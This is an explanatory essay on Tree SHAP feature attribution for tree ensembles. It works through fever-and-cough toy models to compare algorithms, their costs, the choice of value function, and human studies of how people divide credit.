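The fever branch below it also has z = 1/2 and o = 1. For the entry of 1/4, we add 1/12 to the next position and keep 1/12 in place. For the entry of 1/2, we add 1/3 to the next position and keep 1/12 in place. The new list is w = (1/12, 1/6, 1/3), and the branch leads to the leaf with 90.

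Unwinding Fever restores the weights (1/4, 1/2), which sum to 3/4. Fever's credit is 90 · (1 − 1/2) · 3/4 = 33.75. Cough has the same z and o, so it also gets 33.75.

On the path to the leaf with 10, the patient matches the cough branch but not the no-fever branch, so Fever has o = 0. Unwinding Fever again leaves a sum of 3/4, and its credit is 10 · (0 − 1/2) · 3/4 = −3.75. Unwinding Cough leaves a sum of 1/4, because the patient's fever, once known, rules this leaf out. Cough gets 10 · (1 − 1/2) · 1/4 = 1.25.

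| Leaf of Model B | Value | Credit to Cough | Credit to Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 90 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Cough, no fever | 10 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| No cough (two leaves) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 35 | 30 |

These are the SHAP values we found earlier by averaging over the two orders. Leaves the patient never reaches still affect these values, as the row for the value 10 shows, because they contribute to the prediction we expect before we know about the fever.

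### The cost

If no path is longer than D splits, the list never has more than D + 1 rows. EXTEND and UNWIND each go through it once, so each takes O(D) time. An internal node needs only a few of these operations, but a leaf needs one UNWIND for every feature on its path, which takes O(D²) time. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes, so most of the time is spent at the leaves, and the whole tree takes O(LD²). For a model that sums T trees, the SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, so computing them takes O(TLD²). If the trees are balanced, D is about log L, so this becomes O(TL log² L).

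The bound no longer depends on the number of features in the dataset. For 1,000 full trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TLD² is about 10^8, while TL2^M is about 10^36. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining a prediction from an XGBoost model of about this size in 0.08 seconds.

Sampling is the obvious alternative, but it takes much longer to produce stable estimates. For the kidney disease data, which has 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to reduce the noise in their 2019 preprint's explanations to 1% of the tenth-largest feature's effect.

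### Does the code do what it should?

Lundberg and colleagues compared their code with the slow brute-force method on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features, where brute force needs at most 16,384 subsets. This is a good test of an algorithm with so much bookkeeping. It covers the released code but not the pseudocode in the preprint, where EXTEND divides by the old length of the list instead of the new one. Following that pseudocode literally gives 33.75 for both symptoms in Model B, which add up to 67.5 instead of the required 65.

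The test uses fewer than 15 features, so no path can have more than 14 rows to unwind. It therefore provides little evidence about the rounding errors that Karczmarz and colleagues later found on very deep trees.

More importantly, both methods treat unknown features in the same way, by averaging over branches according to cover. If that average is the wrong thing to compute, both will give the same wrong number. "Exact" here means free of sampling error for a given value function, but that function may not correctly describe what happens when a feature is unknown.

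### One background example at a time

The 2019 preprint added a variant, Independent Tree SHAP, which fills in unknown features with the values of a real case from a background dataset instead of using cover. Lundberg and colleagues wanted it to explain a model's loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Explaining the loss can help to find the features that are making a deployed model worse. The loss is not a sum over trees, so adding up each tree's SHAP values doesn't work. Instead, the method compares the patient with one background example at a time and uses an approximation to carry the credits over to the loss. The values are therefore exact for the trees' output but not for the loss.

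With a single background example, the algorithm has nothing to average within a tree. If the patient and the background example go the same way at a node, the algorithm follows them. If they go different ways, it follows both branches and records on each whether the patient or the background example supplied the feature's value, in case the path tests that feature again. At a leaf with value v, let V be the number of features on the path that sent the two different ways, and U the number of those whose values come from the patient. Only sets that contain all U features and none of the other V − U lead to this leaf. Each of the U features gets a credit of v · (U − 1)!(V − U)!/V!, and each of the others gets −v · U!(V − U − 1)!/V!.

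Suppose we compare our patient with someone who has neither symptom. In Model B, the leaf with 90 needs both values from the patient, so each symptom gets 45. The leaf with 10 needs the patient's cough and the other person's lack of fever, so Cough gets 5 and Fever gets −5. Doing this for all four kinds of background patient gives:

| Background patient | Output | Credit to Cough | Credit to Fever |
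|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Fever only | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Cough only | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Both symptoms | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 35 | 30 |

The algorithm passes two numbers up the tree instead of going through all the features at every leaf. One number is for features that come from the patient, and the other is for features that come from the background. At each node where the patient and the background example take different branches, the algorithm adds the appropriate numbers to the value for the feature that the node splits on. The work at each node is constant, so one tree and one background example take O(L) time, and T trees with R background examples take O(TRL). Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background examples in their experiments. With that many, ignoring constant factors, the algorithm takes twice as long as Tree SHAP at depth 10, where D² is 100,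 and over twelve times as long at depth 4.

The averages match Tree SHAP's values because fever and cough are independent in this dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two methods give different attributions when features are correlated. Both methods are exact, so exactness is not a reason to prefer either one.

### Interaction values

In Model A, the patient's SHAP values are 30 and 30, which hides the fact that the two symptoms work only in combination. To make this visible, Lundberg and colleagues divide credit among pairs of features as well. Their SHAP interaction value for features i and j is

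Φ_ij = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!)] · [f_x(S ∪ {i, j}) − f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S ∪ {j}) + f_x(S)]

where S runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket is the amount by which knowing j changes what i adds. The 2 in the first bracket splits the interaction equally, so that Φ_ij and Φ_ji each get half. Whatever remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting its interactions is its main effect.

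With two features, S can only be the empty set, and its weight is 1/2. For Model A, the second bracket is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so the interaction value is 10 in each direction. Each symptom therefore has a main effect of 30 − 10 = 20. The base value of 20, the two main effects and the two halves of the interaction add up to 80.

In Model B the interaction is again 20 in total, and the main effects are 25 for Cough and 20 for Fever. The problem with the Saabas values from the first section is that, in both models, the method assigns the first feature only its main effect and the second feature its main effect plus the entire interaction.

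Tree SHAP needs little modification to compute interaction values. For each feature j, it runs once with j fixed as known and once with j fixed as unknown. Each other feature's interaction value with j is half the difference between its two SHAP values. In Model A, Cough adds 40 if the fever is known and 20 if it isn't, so the interaction value is 10. Repeating this for M features takes O(TMLD²) time. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing the interaction values for the kidney data by sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends exact computation on trees to interactions among any number of features.

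### Faster algorithms

Tree SHAP unwinds every feature separately at every leaf, even though neighbouring leaves share most of their paths. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) removes this duplication by treating the totals for each set size as the coefficients of a polynomial. Adding a feature to the path then multiplies the polynomial by (z + o·y), where the power of y counts the known features. At Model B's leaf with 90, the polynomial is (1/2 + y)². Dividing by Fever's factor leaves 1/2 + y. Weighting both coefficients by 1/2 and adding them gives the 3/4 we found with UNWIND.

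Polynomials can be added, so the algorithm can combine all the leaves below a branch and then divide once for the branch. This lowers the running time for an ensemble from O(TLD²) to O(TLD). Yu and colleagues also store each polynomial as its values at a set of fixed points, which makes multiplication and division fast. But recovering the weighted sum from those values involves inverting a matrix that magnifies rounding errors by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, measured errors up to 10^15 times larger than those of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

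TreeGrad-Shap avoids the coefficients. Suppose each feature becomes known at a random time between 0 and 1. The features then arrive in random order, and if feature i arrives at time t, each of the others is already known with probability t. At a given leaf, i adds on average

v · (o_i − z_i) · (product of (1 − t)·z_j + t·o_j over the other features on the path)

and the average of this over all t is the leaf's share of the Shapley value. The expression is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1. A classical technique, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, finds the exact average of such a polynomial from its values at d/2 points, rounded up. All the weights in that average are positive, so there is no large cancellation to magnify rounding errors.

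For two features, it is enough to evaluate the expression at the single point t = 1/2. Its value there is the leaf's share of the Banzhaf value, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal on Models A and B.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use eight points for trees of any depth, so depth has almost no effect on the amount of computation. On an ordinary processor, their method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP across 12 XGBoost ensembles, with a median of 3.84. It computed interactions between pairs of features 3.8 to 58 times as fast on the ten ensembles where Tree SHAP finished in time. XGBoost's developers switched to the method in version 3.3.0, citing speed and numerical stability (XGBoost, 2026).

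Eight points give exact values only for paths with up to 16 different features. Beyond that the method is an approximation, though in the tests its error was indistinguishable from single-precision rounding error. When Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu grew deeper trees for an image classifier, Tree SHAP's credits stopped adding up properly beyond a depth of 32. So on deep trees the approximate method comes closer to the Shapley values than Tree SHAP, which is exact in theory. The choice of eight points is based on experiments. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) instead calculate in advance how many points will keep the error below a chosen limit, although their guarantee does not cover rounding error.

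Values based on a background dataset are slow to compute directly because every case is compared with every background example. Explaining 100,000 cases against 500,000 background examples takes 50 billion comparisons. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents an algorithm called WOODELF that avoids most of this work. At a given leaf, all that matters about a case is which splits on the path it passes, and many cases share the same pattern of passes and failures. WOODELF counts how many background examples have each pattern, calculates the credits for pairs of patterns, and looks up each case's pattern. It explained 3 million cases against 5 million background examples in 162 seconds.

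The number of pairs grows quickly with depth. For each feature on the path, the case and the background example can both pass, only the case can pass, or only the background example can pass. If both fail, no mixture of the two reaches the leaf. With three possibilities per feature, there are 3^D pairs. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, noticed that the credits when both pass are the sum of the credits in the other two situations. Those credits therefore don't need to be stored, which reduces the factor of 3^D to roughly 2^D. On a fraud dataset with 118,108 cases to explain and 472,432 background examples, their method took 104 seconds for 100 trees of depth 12, while WOODELF took 58 minutes. They estimated that the standard shap package would take 97 days. At depth 21 their method still took three hours, because its running time remains exponential in depth.

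| Algorithm | How it fills in unknown features | Cost of explaining n cases |
|---|---|---|
| Slow method | Cover | nTL2^M |
| Tree SHAP | Cover | nTLD² |
| Linear TreeShap, TreeGrad-Shap | Cover | nTLD |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP (eight points) | Cover | nTL |
| Independent Tree SHAP | R background examples | nTRL |
| WOODELF-HD | R background examples | RTL + nTLD + TL2^D·D² |

Li and colleagues made Shapley values fast and stable to compute, but they argue against using them to rank features. They want a ranking to identify a set of features that raises the prediction when only those features are known and lowers it when they are missing. They prove that with more than three features, any attribution that is linear in the value function, as Shapley and Banzhaf values are, cannot reliably tell some pairs of sets apart by this standard, because it compresses 2^M numbers into M. This is a worst-case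 result and doesn't show how often a ranking goes wrong on real trees.

On nine datasets, they revealed features from the top of each ranking down, and their own ranking method raised predictions faster than Shapley values did. Their method had some advantage because it directly optimises a goal closely related to that test. But TreeGrad-Shap computed the Shapley values, so numerical error can't explain why those values did worse.

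## What does it mean to leave a feature out, and how much does the choice matter?

All of these algorithms compute Shapley values for a value function f_x(S), which needs a rule for the features outside S. A tree that tests for a cough cannot produce an output without a value for cough. SHAP methods leave the model as it is and average its output over possible values of the unknown features, but they differ in which values they use and how heavily they weight them. Even on a tree that tests only two features, the choice of values and weights can triple one feature's credit.

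### The conditional, interventional and path-dependent versions

The conditional value function averages the model's output over the cases that match the patient on every known feature:

f_x(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where X is a random case from the population and X_S stands for its values on the features in S. If we know only that the patient has a fever, this is the mean output among people with a fever.

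The interventional value function keeps the patient's known values and takes the rest from random members of the whole population, whether or not they resemble the patient:

f_x(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

If we know only about the fever, we take a random person's cough status, run the model on the combination, and average the outputs over many people. Some papers call the conditional version "observational" and the interventional version "marginal".

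The path-dependent value function is the cover-weighted walk down the tree that the original Tree SHAP uses.

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, which are hard to compute. They used the interventional version as an approximation, assuming that the features are independent. If that assumption holds, people with a fever are no more likely than others to have a cough, and all three value functions give the same result.

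### Fever and cough, now correlated

Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the symptoms tend to occur together, so that 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. The mean output is then 32, which leaves 48 points to divide between the two symptoms for a patient with both.

Among patients with a fever, 80% also have a cough, so the conditional value of knowing only the fever is 0.8 · 80 = 64. Half of all patients have a cough, so the interventional value is 0.5 · 80 = 40.

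The path-dependent value depends on the tree. Suppose the tree splits on Fever first. If we know only the fever, we enter the fever branch, where 80% of the training examples have a cough, and get 64. If we know only the cough, we average the two branches at the root, each with half of the cover, and get 0.5 · 80 + 0.5 · 0 = 40.

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional | Path-dependent, Fever first | Path-dependent, Cough first |
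|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Fever | 64 | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| Cough | 64 | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **SHAP value of Fever** | 24 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| **SHAP value of Cough** | 24 | 24 | 12 | 36 |

On this tree, the path-dependent version uses the conditional value for the feature at the root and the interventional value for the feature below it. The two symptoms are equally common and affect the model's output in the same way, but whichever one the tree splits on first gets three times as much credit as the other.

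The Saabas method gives Fever 32 and Cough 16 on the tree that splits on Fever first. Averaging over both orders, which is meant to remove the effect of the tree's layout, makes the attributions more uneven here, because in the order that Saabas ignores, Cough adds only 8 points and Fever then adds 40.

The conditional and interventional versions both give 24 and 24 only because the symptoms are interchangeable for this patient. For a patient with a fever and no cough, whose output is 0, the conditional version gives Fever 16 and Cough −48, while the interventional version gives Fever 4 and Cough −36. Fever's value is higher under the conditional version because a fever is evidence of a cough, and the model's output depends on the combination.

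The interventional version also leaves a choice when several features are unknown. We can take all their values from the same person, as above, or draw each from a different person. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the two procedures differ, using an AND of two correlated features. In our example, separate draws would put the mean output at 80 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 20 instead of 32, and each symptom would get 30.

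None of this can appear in the original Models A and B, because their leaves all hold the same number of samples, which makes the symptoms independent. The trees that Lundberg and colleagues used to argue for SHAP values therefore cannot show how much the values depend on the value function.

### Consistent with respect to what?

Young's theorem applies once we have chosen a value function f_x. For each f_x, exactly one way of dividing the credit is locally accurate, symmetric and consistent. Each column in the table above therefore contains the unique SHAP values for its own f_x, and we need a reason other than these axioms to choose between columns.

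Sundararajan and Najmi trace the trouble to people reading the axioms as guarantees about the model f, when the axioms constrain how credit depends on f_x. One of their examples is a model that adds up two independent features. With our symptoms, suppose the model adds 10 points for a fever, which 10% of patients have, and 10 for a cough, which half of them have. A patient with both gets 9 points for the fever and 5 for the cough, although the model treats the symptoms identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, because the attribution explains why this patient's output differs from the average, and the rarer symptom contributes more to that difference. Their reply seems right, but it implies that the axiom doesn't mean what a casual reader would think.

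Consistency suffers more. Suppose the symptoms tend to occur apart, so that 10% of patients have both, 10% have neither, and 40% have each one alone. Model A again outputs 80 for both symptoms, and Model B again adds 10 for a cough. In Model A the two possible roots tie, so let it split on Fever first. In Model B, a greedy algorithm would split on Cough first, because this reduces the mean squared error by 169, against 25 for Fever. For a patient with both symptoms, the attributions are:

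| Method | Cough, Model A | Cough, Model B | Fever, Model A | Fever, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | 36 | 42.5 | 36 | 34.5 |
| Interventional SHAP | 36 | 41 | 36 | 36 |
| Path-dependent SHAP | 48 | 29 | 24 | 48 |
| Saabas | 64 | 13 | 8 | 64 |

Cough has a larger effect in Model B for every patient, but its path-dependent SHAP value falls from 48 to 29. Lundberg and colleagues rejected gain and the Saabas method because of this same reversal. Averaging over feature orders reduces the reversal but does not remove it.

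The consistency axiom still technically holds. Cough's marginal contributions to the path-dependent f_x fall from 32 and 64 in Model A to 13 and 45 in Model B, so the axiom allows its credit to fall too. But they fall because the tree's layout changed, not because the model relies less on coughs.

This reversal can't happen with interventional values as long as both models use the same background data. Each marginal contribution is the average change in the model's output when the patient's value for one feature replaces a background person's. If every such change is larger in one model than in the other, the feature also gets more credit in that model. Conditional values lack this guarantee, and fever's falls from 36 to 34.5 even though both models respond to a fever in exactly the same way.

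### Does Tree SHAP compute conditional expectations?

Lundberg and colleagues presented the cover-weighted walk as a way to compute conditional expectations. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) refutes this with a dataset of six cases and two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2. Two cases have the values (0, 0), one has (0, 1), one has (1, 0) and two have (1, 1). The tree splits on X1 and then on X2, so each combination has its own leaf.

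Suppose we know only that X2 is 0. Three of the six cases match, two with X1 = 0 and one with X1 = 1, so the conditional expectation is 2/3 · F(0, 0) + 1/3 · F(1, 0), where F is the tree's output. The walk starts at the root, where X1 is unknown and each branch holds three cases, so it returns 1/2 · F(0, 0) + 1/2 · F(1, 0). If F(0, 0) is 60 and F(1, 0) is 0, the correct answer is 40, but the walk returns 30.

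The walk gives the wrong value because it ignores the dependence between X1 and X2. Knowing that X2 is 0 makes X1 = 0 more likely, but the walk keeps the weights at the root at one half. The same mistake is why we got 40 instead of 64 for a known cough on the tree that splits on Fever first.

In an email quoted by Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg explained that the method assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". If this means the distribution recorded in the covers, the assumption doesn't make the claim true. The covers in the six-case tree determine how often every combination of feature values occurs, but the walk still gets the conditional expectation wrong.

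A better algorithm is unlikely to fix this. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact conditional SHAP values over a dataset is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No algorithm can do this for all decision trees in polynomial time unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for trees if the features are independent. Correlation can make it hard even for a model that just returns one of its inputs. They prove this for features that follow a naive Bayes distribution, one of the simplest kinds with any dependence.

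With conditional values, we also can't explain each tree using only the features it tests and then add up the results, a shortcut that Tree SHAP relies on. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a rare case in which x and y are both 5, while in all other cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. Learning either feature is enough to identify the rare case. If we explain the model y² in that case using y alone, y gets 22.5, and y gets nothing from the model x. But for the sum y² + x, each feature gets 13.25. They call this a failure of linearity. It disappears if we explain both models using both features, but then for every tree in an ensemble we have to assign credit to features that the tree never tests.

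### Two trees that compute the same function

In the correlated example, the same function on the same data receives two different attributions. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case that a training algorithm could plausibly produce. Two features, X1 and X2, each range from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 if X2 is negative. If X2 is positive, the output is 1 when X1 is negative and 2 when X1 is positive.

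One tree splits on X2 first and then, in the upper half of the square, on X1. The other splits on X1 first and then on X2 on both sides. The lower left quarter of the square holds 33% of the cases, the lower right 1%, the upper left 27% and the upper right 39%. For any case in the upper left, these numbers lead to the following values:

| Known features | Path-dependent, X2 first | Path-dependent, X1 first | Interventional, either tree |
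|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.740 | 1.740 | 1.740 |
| X1 | 1.350 | 1.567 | 1.350 |
| X2 | 1.591 | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **SHAP value of X1** | −0.490 | −0.287 | −0.395 |
| **SHAP value of X2** | −0.250 | −0.453 | −0.345 |

The top feature therefore changes for at least 27% of the cases. Filom and colleagues rank features by their signed values, so X2 ranks first in the tree that tests it first. Both features lower the output in this region, so ranking them by size, as many users would, puts X1 first in that tree instead. The order still reverses between the trees.

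Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that a greedy algorithm would score the two trees almost equally. After the first split, the remaining mean squared error is about 0.160 if the tree splits on X2 and 0.158 if it splits on X1, so a slightly different sample could change which tree the algorithm builds. More data would not make the two attributions agree, because the covers would converge to the percentages above, which already produce the discrepancy.

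A feature can also get credit for a split that doesn't affect the output. In the earlier example of symptoms that tend to occur together, suppose the model outputs 80 for a fever whether or not the patient has a cough. A tree with a single split on Fever gives Fever 40 points and Cough none. A tree that splits on Cough first and then on Fever on both sides computes the same function, but its path-dependent values are 28 for Fever and 12 for Cough. Greedy training would not normally split on Cough first, but random forests often limit each split to a random subset of features, which may not include Fever.

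These examples prove that the layout can matter, but they don't show that it usually matters much. The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021), which computes path-dependent and interventional values for models of artificial data, breast cancer survival and mortality. The two kinds of values were nearly identical, at least compared with those from a third method that the paper introduces. As with Saabas values, some of the distortion may average out over an ensemble whose trees have different layouts.

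### Stopping at the first unknown feature

In the third method, Eject, Campbell and colleagues first give every internal node a value, the same way training gives one to each leaf. To find f_x(S), they follow the patient down the tree until they reach a node that tests an unknown feature, and return that node's value. They never average over branches, so parts of the tree off the patient's decision path can't affect the result.

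They want this because they think a feature should get no credit for a patient's prediction if the model did not use it to make that prediction. Their example is a tree that tests x1 at the root, x2 on the left and x3 on the right. A patient who goes left is never tested on x3. Suppose the leaves output −1 or +1, and this patient would have reached a +1 leaf if sent right. Tree SHAP still gives x3 a credit equal to the share of training examples in the −1 leaf beside that +1 leaf, because when x1 is unknown the patient might go right, and knowing x3 then raises the expected output. The interventional version gives x3 the same credit, while Eject gives it zero.

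Whether x3 should get a value of zero depends on the question. If a doctor asks which measurements the model used for this patient, the answer should leave out x3. But SHAP values explain the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction, and that average includes the right-hand side of the tree, so x3 can get a nonzero value.

Eject's focus on the path makes it depend even more on the tree's layout. If each internal node's value is the mean output there, Eject gives Fever 40 and Cough 20 in the original Model A, where the symptoms are independent and the other three value functions give each symptom 30. In Model B, Cough's credit rises by 25 points to 45. Only 2.5 of those points come from the change in the function, and the rest come from Cough's move to the root. Filom and colleagues also show that Eject can give different attributions to two trees that compute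 the same function.

The choice between Eject and Tree SHAP can change the explanation of a single patient's prediction. Campbell and colleagues trained 100 boosted trees on 500 people from a US health survey to predict ten-year survival. For several of the people whose deaths the model predicted, Tree SHAP gave age about 50% more credit than Eject did. In a model of breast cancer survival, Eject gave large credits to two genes for one patient, and Tree SHAP gave both genes moderate credits with the opposite sign.

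### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Of the two versions that do not depend on the tree's layout, Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional one. They separate a person's real features from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. In the real world, fever and cough may share a cause, and nobody may know how. Inside the computer, only the inputs cause the output. To find out what an input does, we set it to a value and leave the others alone, as in an experiment. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, the interventional value function is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the algorithm's output. By this argument, Lundberg and Lee had used the right quantity but wrongly treated it as an approximation to the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately.

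Their main example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, on data where the two are always equal. The conditional version splits the credit evenly between them, while the interventional version gives the ignored input nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model they fitted to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a feature that the law or company policy forbids it to use.

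Sundararajan and Najmi also object to a problem with estimation. If a patient has a measurement that nobody else in the dataset shares, knowing that measurement identifies the patient. When this is true of every feature, all the features get equal credit, regardless of how the model uses them. Continuous measurements are often unique, and adding a tiny amount of noise makes nearly all of them unique. One can instead average over patients with similar values, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions when they changed how similar the patients had to be.

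One argument for conditional values is that they avoid testing the model on made-up combinations of features. Suppose fever and cough always occur together and half of all patients have them. One model outputs 80 for a fever, another outputs 80 for a cough, and a third outputs 80 only for both. Otherwise they output 0, so all three agree on every real patient. For a patient with both symptoms, the interventional version gives fever 40 points in the first model, 0 in the second and 20 in the third. The values differ because this version also tests the models on imaginary patients with only one symptom. The training data don't constrain a model's output for such patients, so the differences may be accidents of how the algorithm built the tree. The conditional version gives each symptom 20 points in all three models.

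Someone who cares about the model can reply that the differences are real. If a clerk forgets to record the cough, only the model that reads just fever will make the same prediction as before. The models' predictions will also differ at a hospital where patients have one symptom without the other. The conditional version hides these differences, which an engineer would need to know about.

The conditional version is more useful when the question is about the people the model describes. A researcher looking for signs of a disease would want to know that a cough is informative, even if the model gets all its information from the fever. For discrimination audits, the better version depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a lender's model reads an applicant's sex could be misled by the conditional version, which can give sex credit even when the model doesn't use it. The interventional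 version gives sex no credit in that case, so an auditor checking whether the scores track sex through other entries on the form may miss the problem.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. Lundberg and Lee co-wrote the paper, so by then they no longer treated the 2017 conditional definition as the only correct one. "True to the model" usually refers to the interventional version and "true to the data" to the conditional one, though Campbell and colleagues reverse the labels.

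Lundberg and colleagues mostly presented Tree SHAP as a way to explain what a trained tree ensemble computes, and for that purpose Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument. It is harder to say what the path-dependent values measure. They depend on the tree's layout as well as the function it computes, and they don't describe the population correctly either. Their main advantage is that they need no background data.

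### What the software computes

Janzing and colleagues note that the tree explainer in the shap library, the standard software for SHAP values, changed in line with their argument. Its feature_perturbation setting selects the interventional or the path-dependent version. According to Campbell and colleagues, the interventional version was the default in 2021 when the user supplied a reference dataset, and Filom and colleagues also described it as the default in 2023. XGBoost's built-in attributions instead use cover to fill in unknown features. Two analysts can therefore report "SHAP values" for the same model and disagree about which feature matters most.

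Using the interventional version still requires choosing background data. A larger background dataset reduces the error in the estimated values but slows the computation. The library's documentation recommended between 100 and 1,000 cases when Filom and colleagues consulted it. They avoid this trade-off for models built with the CatBoost package, whose trees by default use the same test at every node of a level. The leaves of such a tree store enough information about the training set to calculate interventional values without a separate background dataset.

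The choice of background also determines which question the attribution answers. Sundararajan and Najmi propose comparing each case with a single baseline. They prove that a list of axioms about the model itself leads to a unique attribution once the user has chosen the baseline, which the axioms do not determine. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

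### Uncertain leaves

Even after the value function is chosen, the leaf values are only estimates. A leaf with 50 training cases, 30 of them diabetic, outputs a probability of 0.6, and a few more cases could change it. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) works out how much such changes affect SHAP values. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so if the tree's splits and branch weights stay fixed, ranges for the leaf values give a range for each SHAP value.

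To get those ranges, Zhu and colleagues imagine adding a few cases of unknown class. Two extra cases in the leaf above could both be healthy or both be diabetic, so its output could range from 30/52 to 32/52, or about 0.58 to 0.62. The user chooses the total number of extra cases. For each feature, the algorithm separately finds the distribution of those cases among the leaves that gives the lowest attribution and the one that gives the highest.

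Zhu and colleagues tried this on a tree of depth six that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. For one patient whom the tree classified as healthy, low blood glucose had a SHAP value of −0.137 and low body mass index had −0.130. With two extra cases, the size of the glucose value ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 and that of the body mass index value from 0.122 to 0.135. Because these ranges overlap, they treat the order of the two features as ambiguous. Both ranges are well above the range for age, which is 0.053 to 0.073. Overlap alone does not prove that the order can change, because the two extremes may require different leaf values. As they point out, calculating the range of the difference between the two SHAP values would be a sharper test.

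The ranges are a reasonable guide to which attributions are fragile. Zhu and colleagues retrained their models on 100 resampled versions of the training data and measured how far each SHAP value moved. For random forests, the SHAP values of features with wider ranges tended to move more, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 across four datasets. For single trees, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57, perhaps because retraining a single tree can change its splits, which the method holds fixed.

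The ranges also leave out uncertainty about the value function. In the correlated example, with path-dependent values, the method could show how far Fever's 36 points might move if the leaf values were slightly off, but it would not show that an equally good tree with Cough at the root gives Fever 12 points.

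## Do people divide the credit on a small tree as SHAP does?

Whether the axioms are reasonable is partly a matter of judgment, so Lundberg and colleagues also asked people to divide the credit themselves. They ran studies in 2017, 2018 and 2019 with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. SHAP values matched the most common answers better than the rival methods did. But in nearly every question on which the methods gave different answers, the two features played identical roles, so any rule that gives such features equal credit would have matched just as well.

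### Sickness scores and prize money

Lundberg and Lee ran the first two studies for their 2017 paper. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with explanations from people who understand the model.

The first study used a sickness score of 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the fever and the cough.

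One way to find the SHAP values is to compare this patient with someone who has neither symptom. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5 points and the other lowers it by 3, so each symptom gets the average, 1. If we instead compare the patient with a population in which all four combinations are equally common, the mean score is 3. Learning of one symptom raises the expected score to 3.5 and learning of the other lowers it to 2, so each symptom gets an average of −0.5. Only the first comparison fits the task, because the participants had 2 points to divide.

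In the second study, 52 people read a short story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them got. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so together they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The first two men split the first $4 equally because either could have earned it alone, and the first man gets the last dollar because only he could have earned it.

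Lundberg and Lee compared people's answers with those of SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for altered versions of a case, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. Such a fit can produce Shapley values only with particular weights. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and its credits can violate local accuracy or consistency. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares the output with the output for a reference input and passes the difference back through the network's layers. Lundberg and Lee found that people's explanations agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods.

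The prize-money question is the most informative one in any of the three papers, because its Shapley answer isn't an equal split. Someone who thinks only the winner matters would answer $5, $0 and $0, and someone dividing in proportion to the scores would give the first two men about $2.78 and $2.22. However, because the question is about people who earned money together, participants may have been thinking about what each man deserved, which doesn't apply to a feature such as fever. The story is also close to the setting for which Shapley devised the value, so agreement with the Shapley answer here is weaker evidence that people would divide credit for a prediction the same way.

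### Sixty points of risk

The 2018 study used Model A, which outputs 80 only if a patient has both fever and cough. Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree to 34 people, not selected for expertise in machine learning, and described its output as the risk of a disease. They said that learning a person had both symptoms had raised that person's risk from 20 to 80. The participants then divided the 60-point increase between Fever and Cough, and could enter any numbers they chose.

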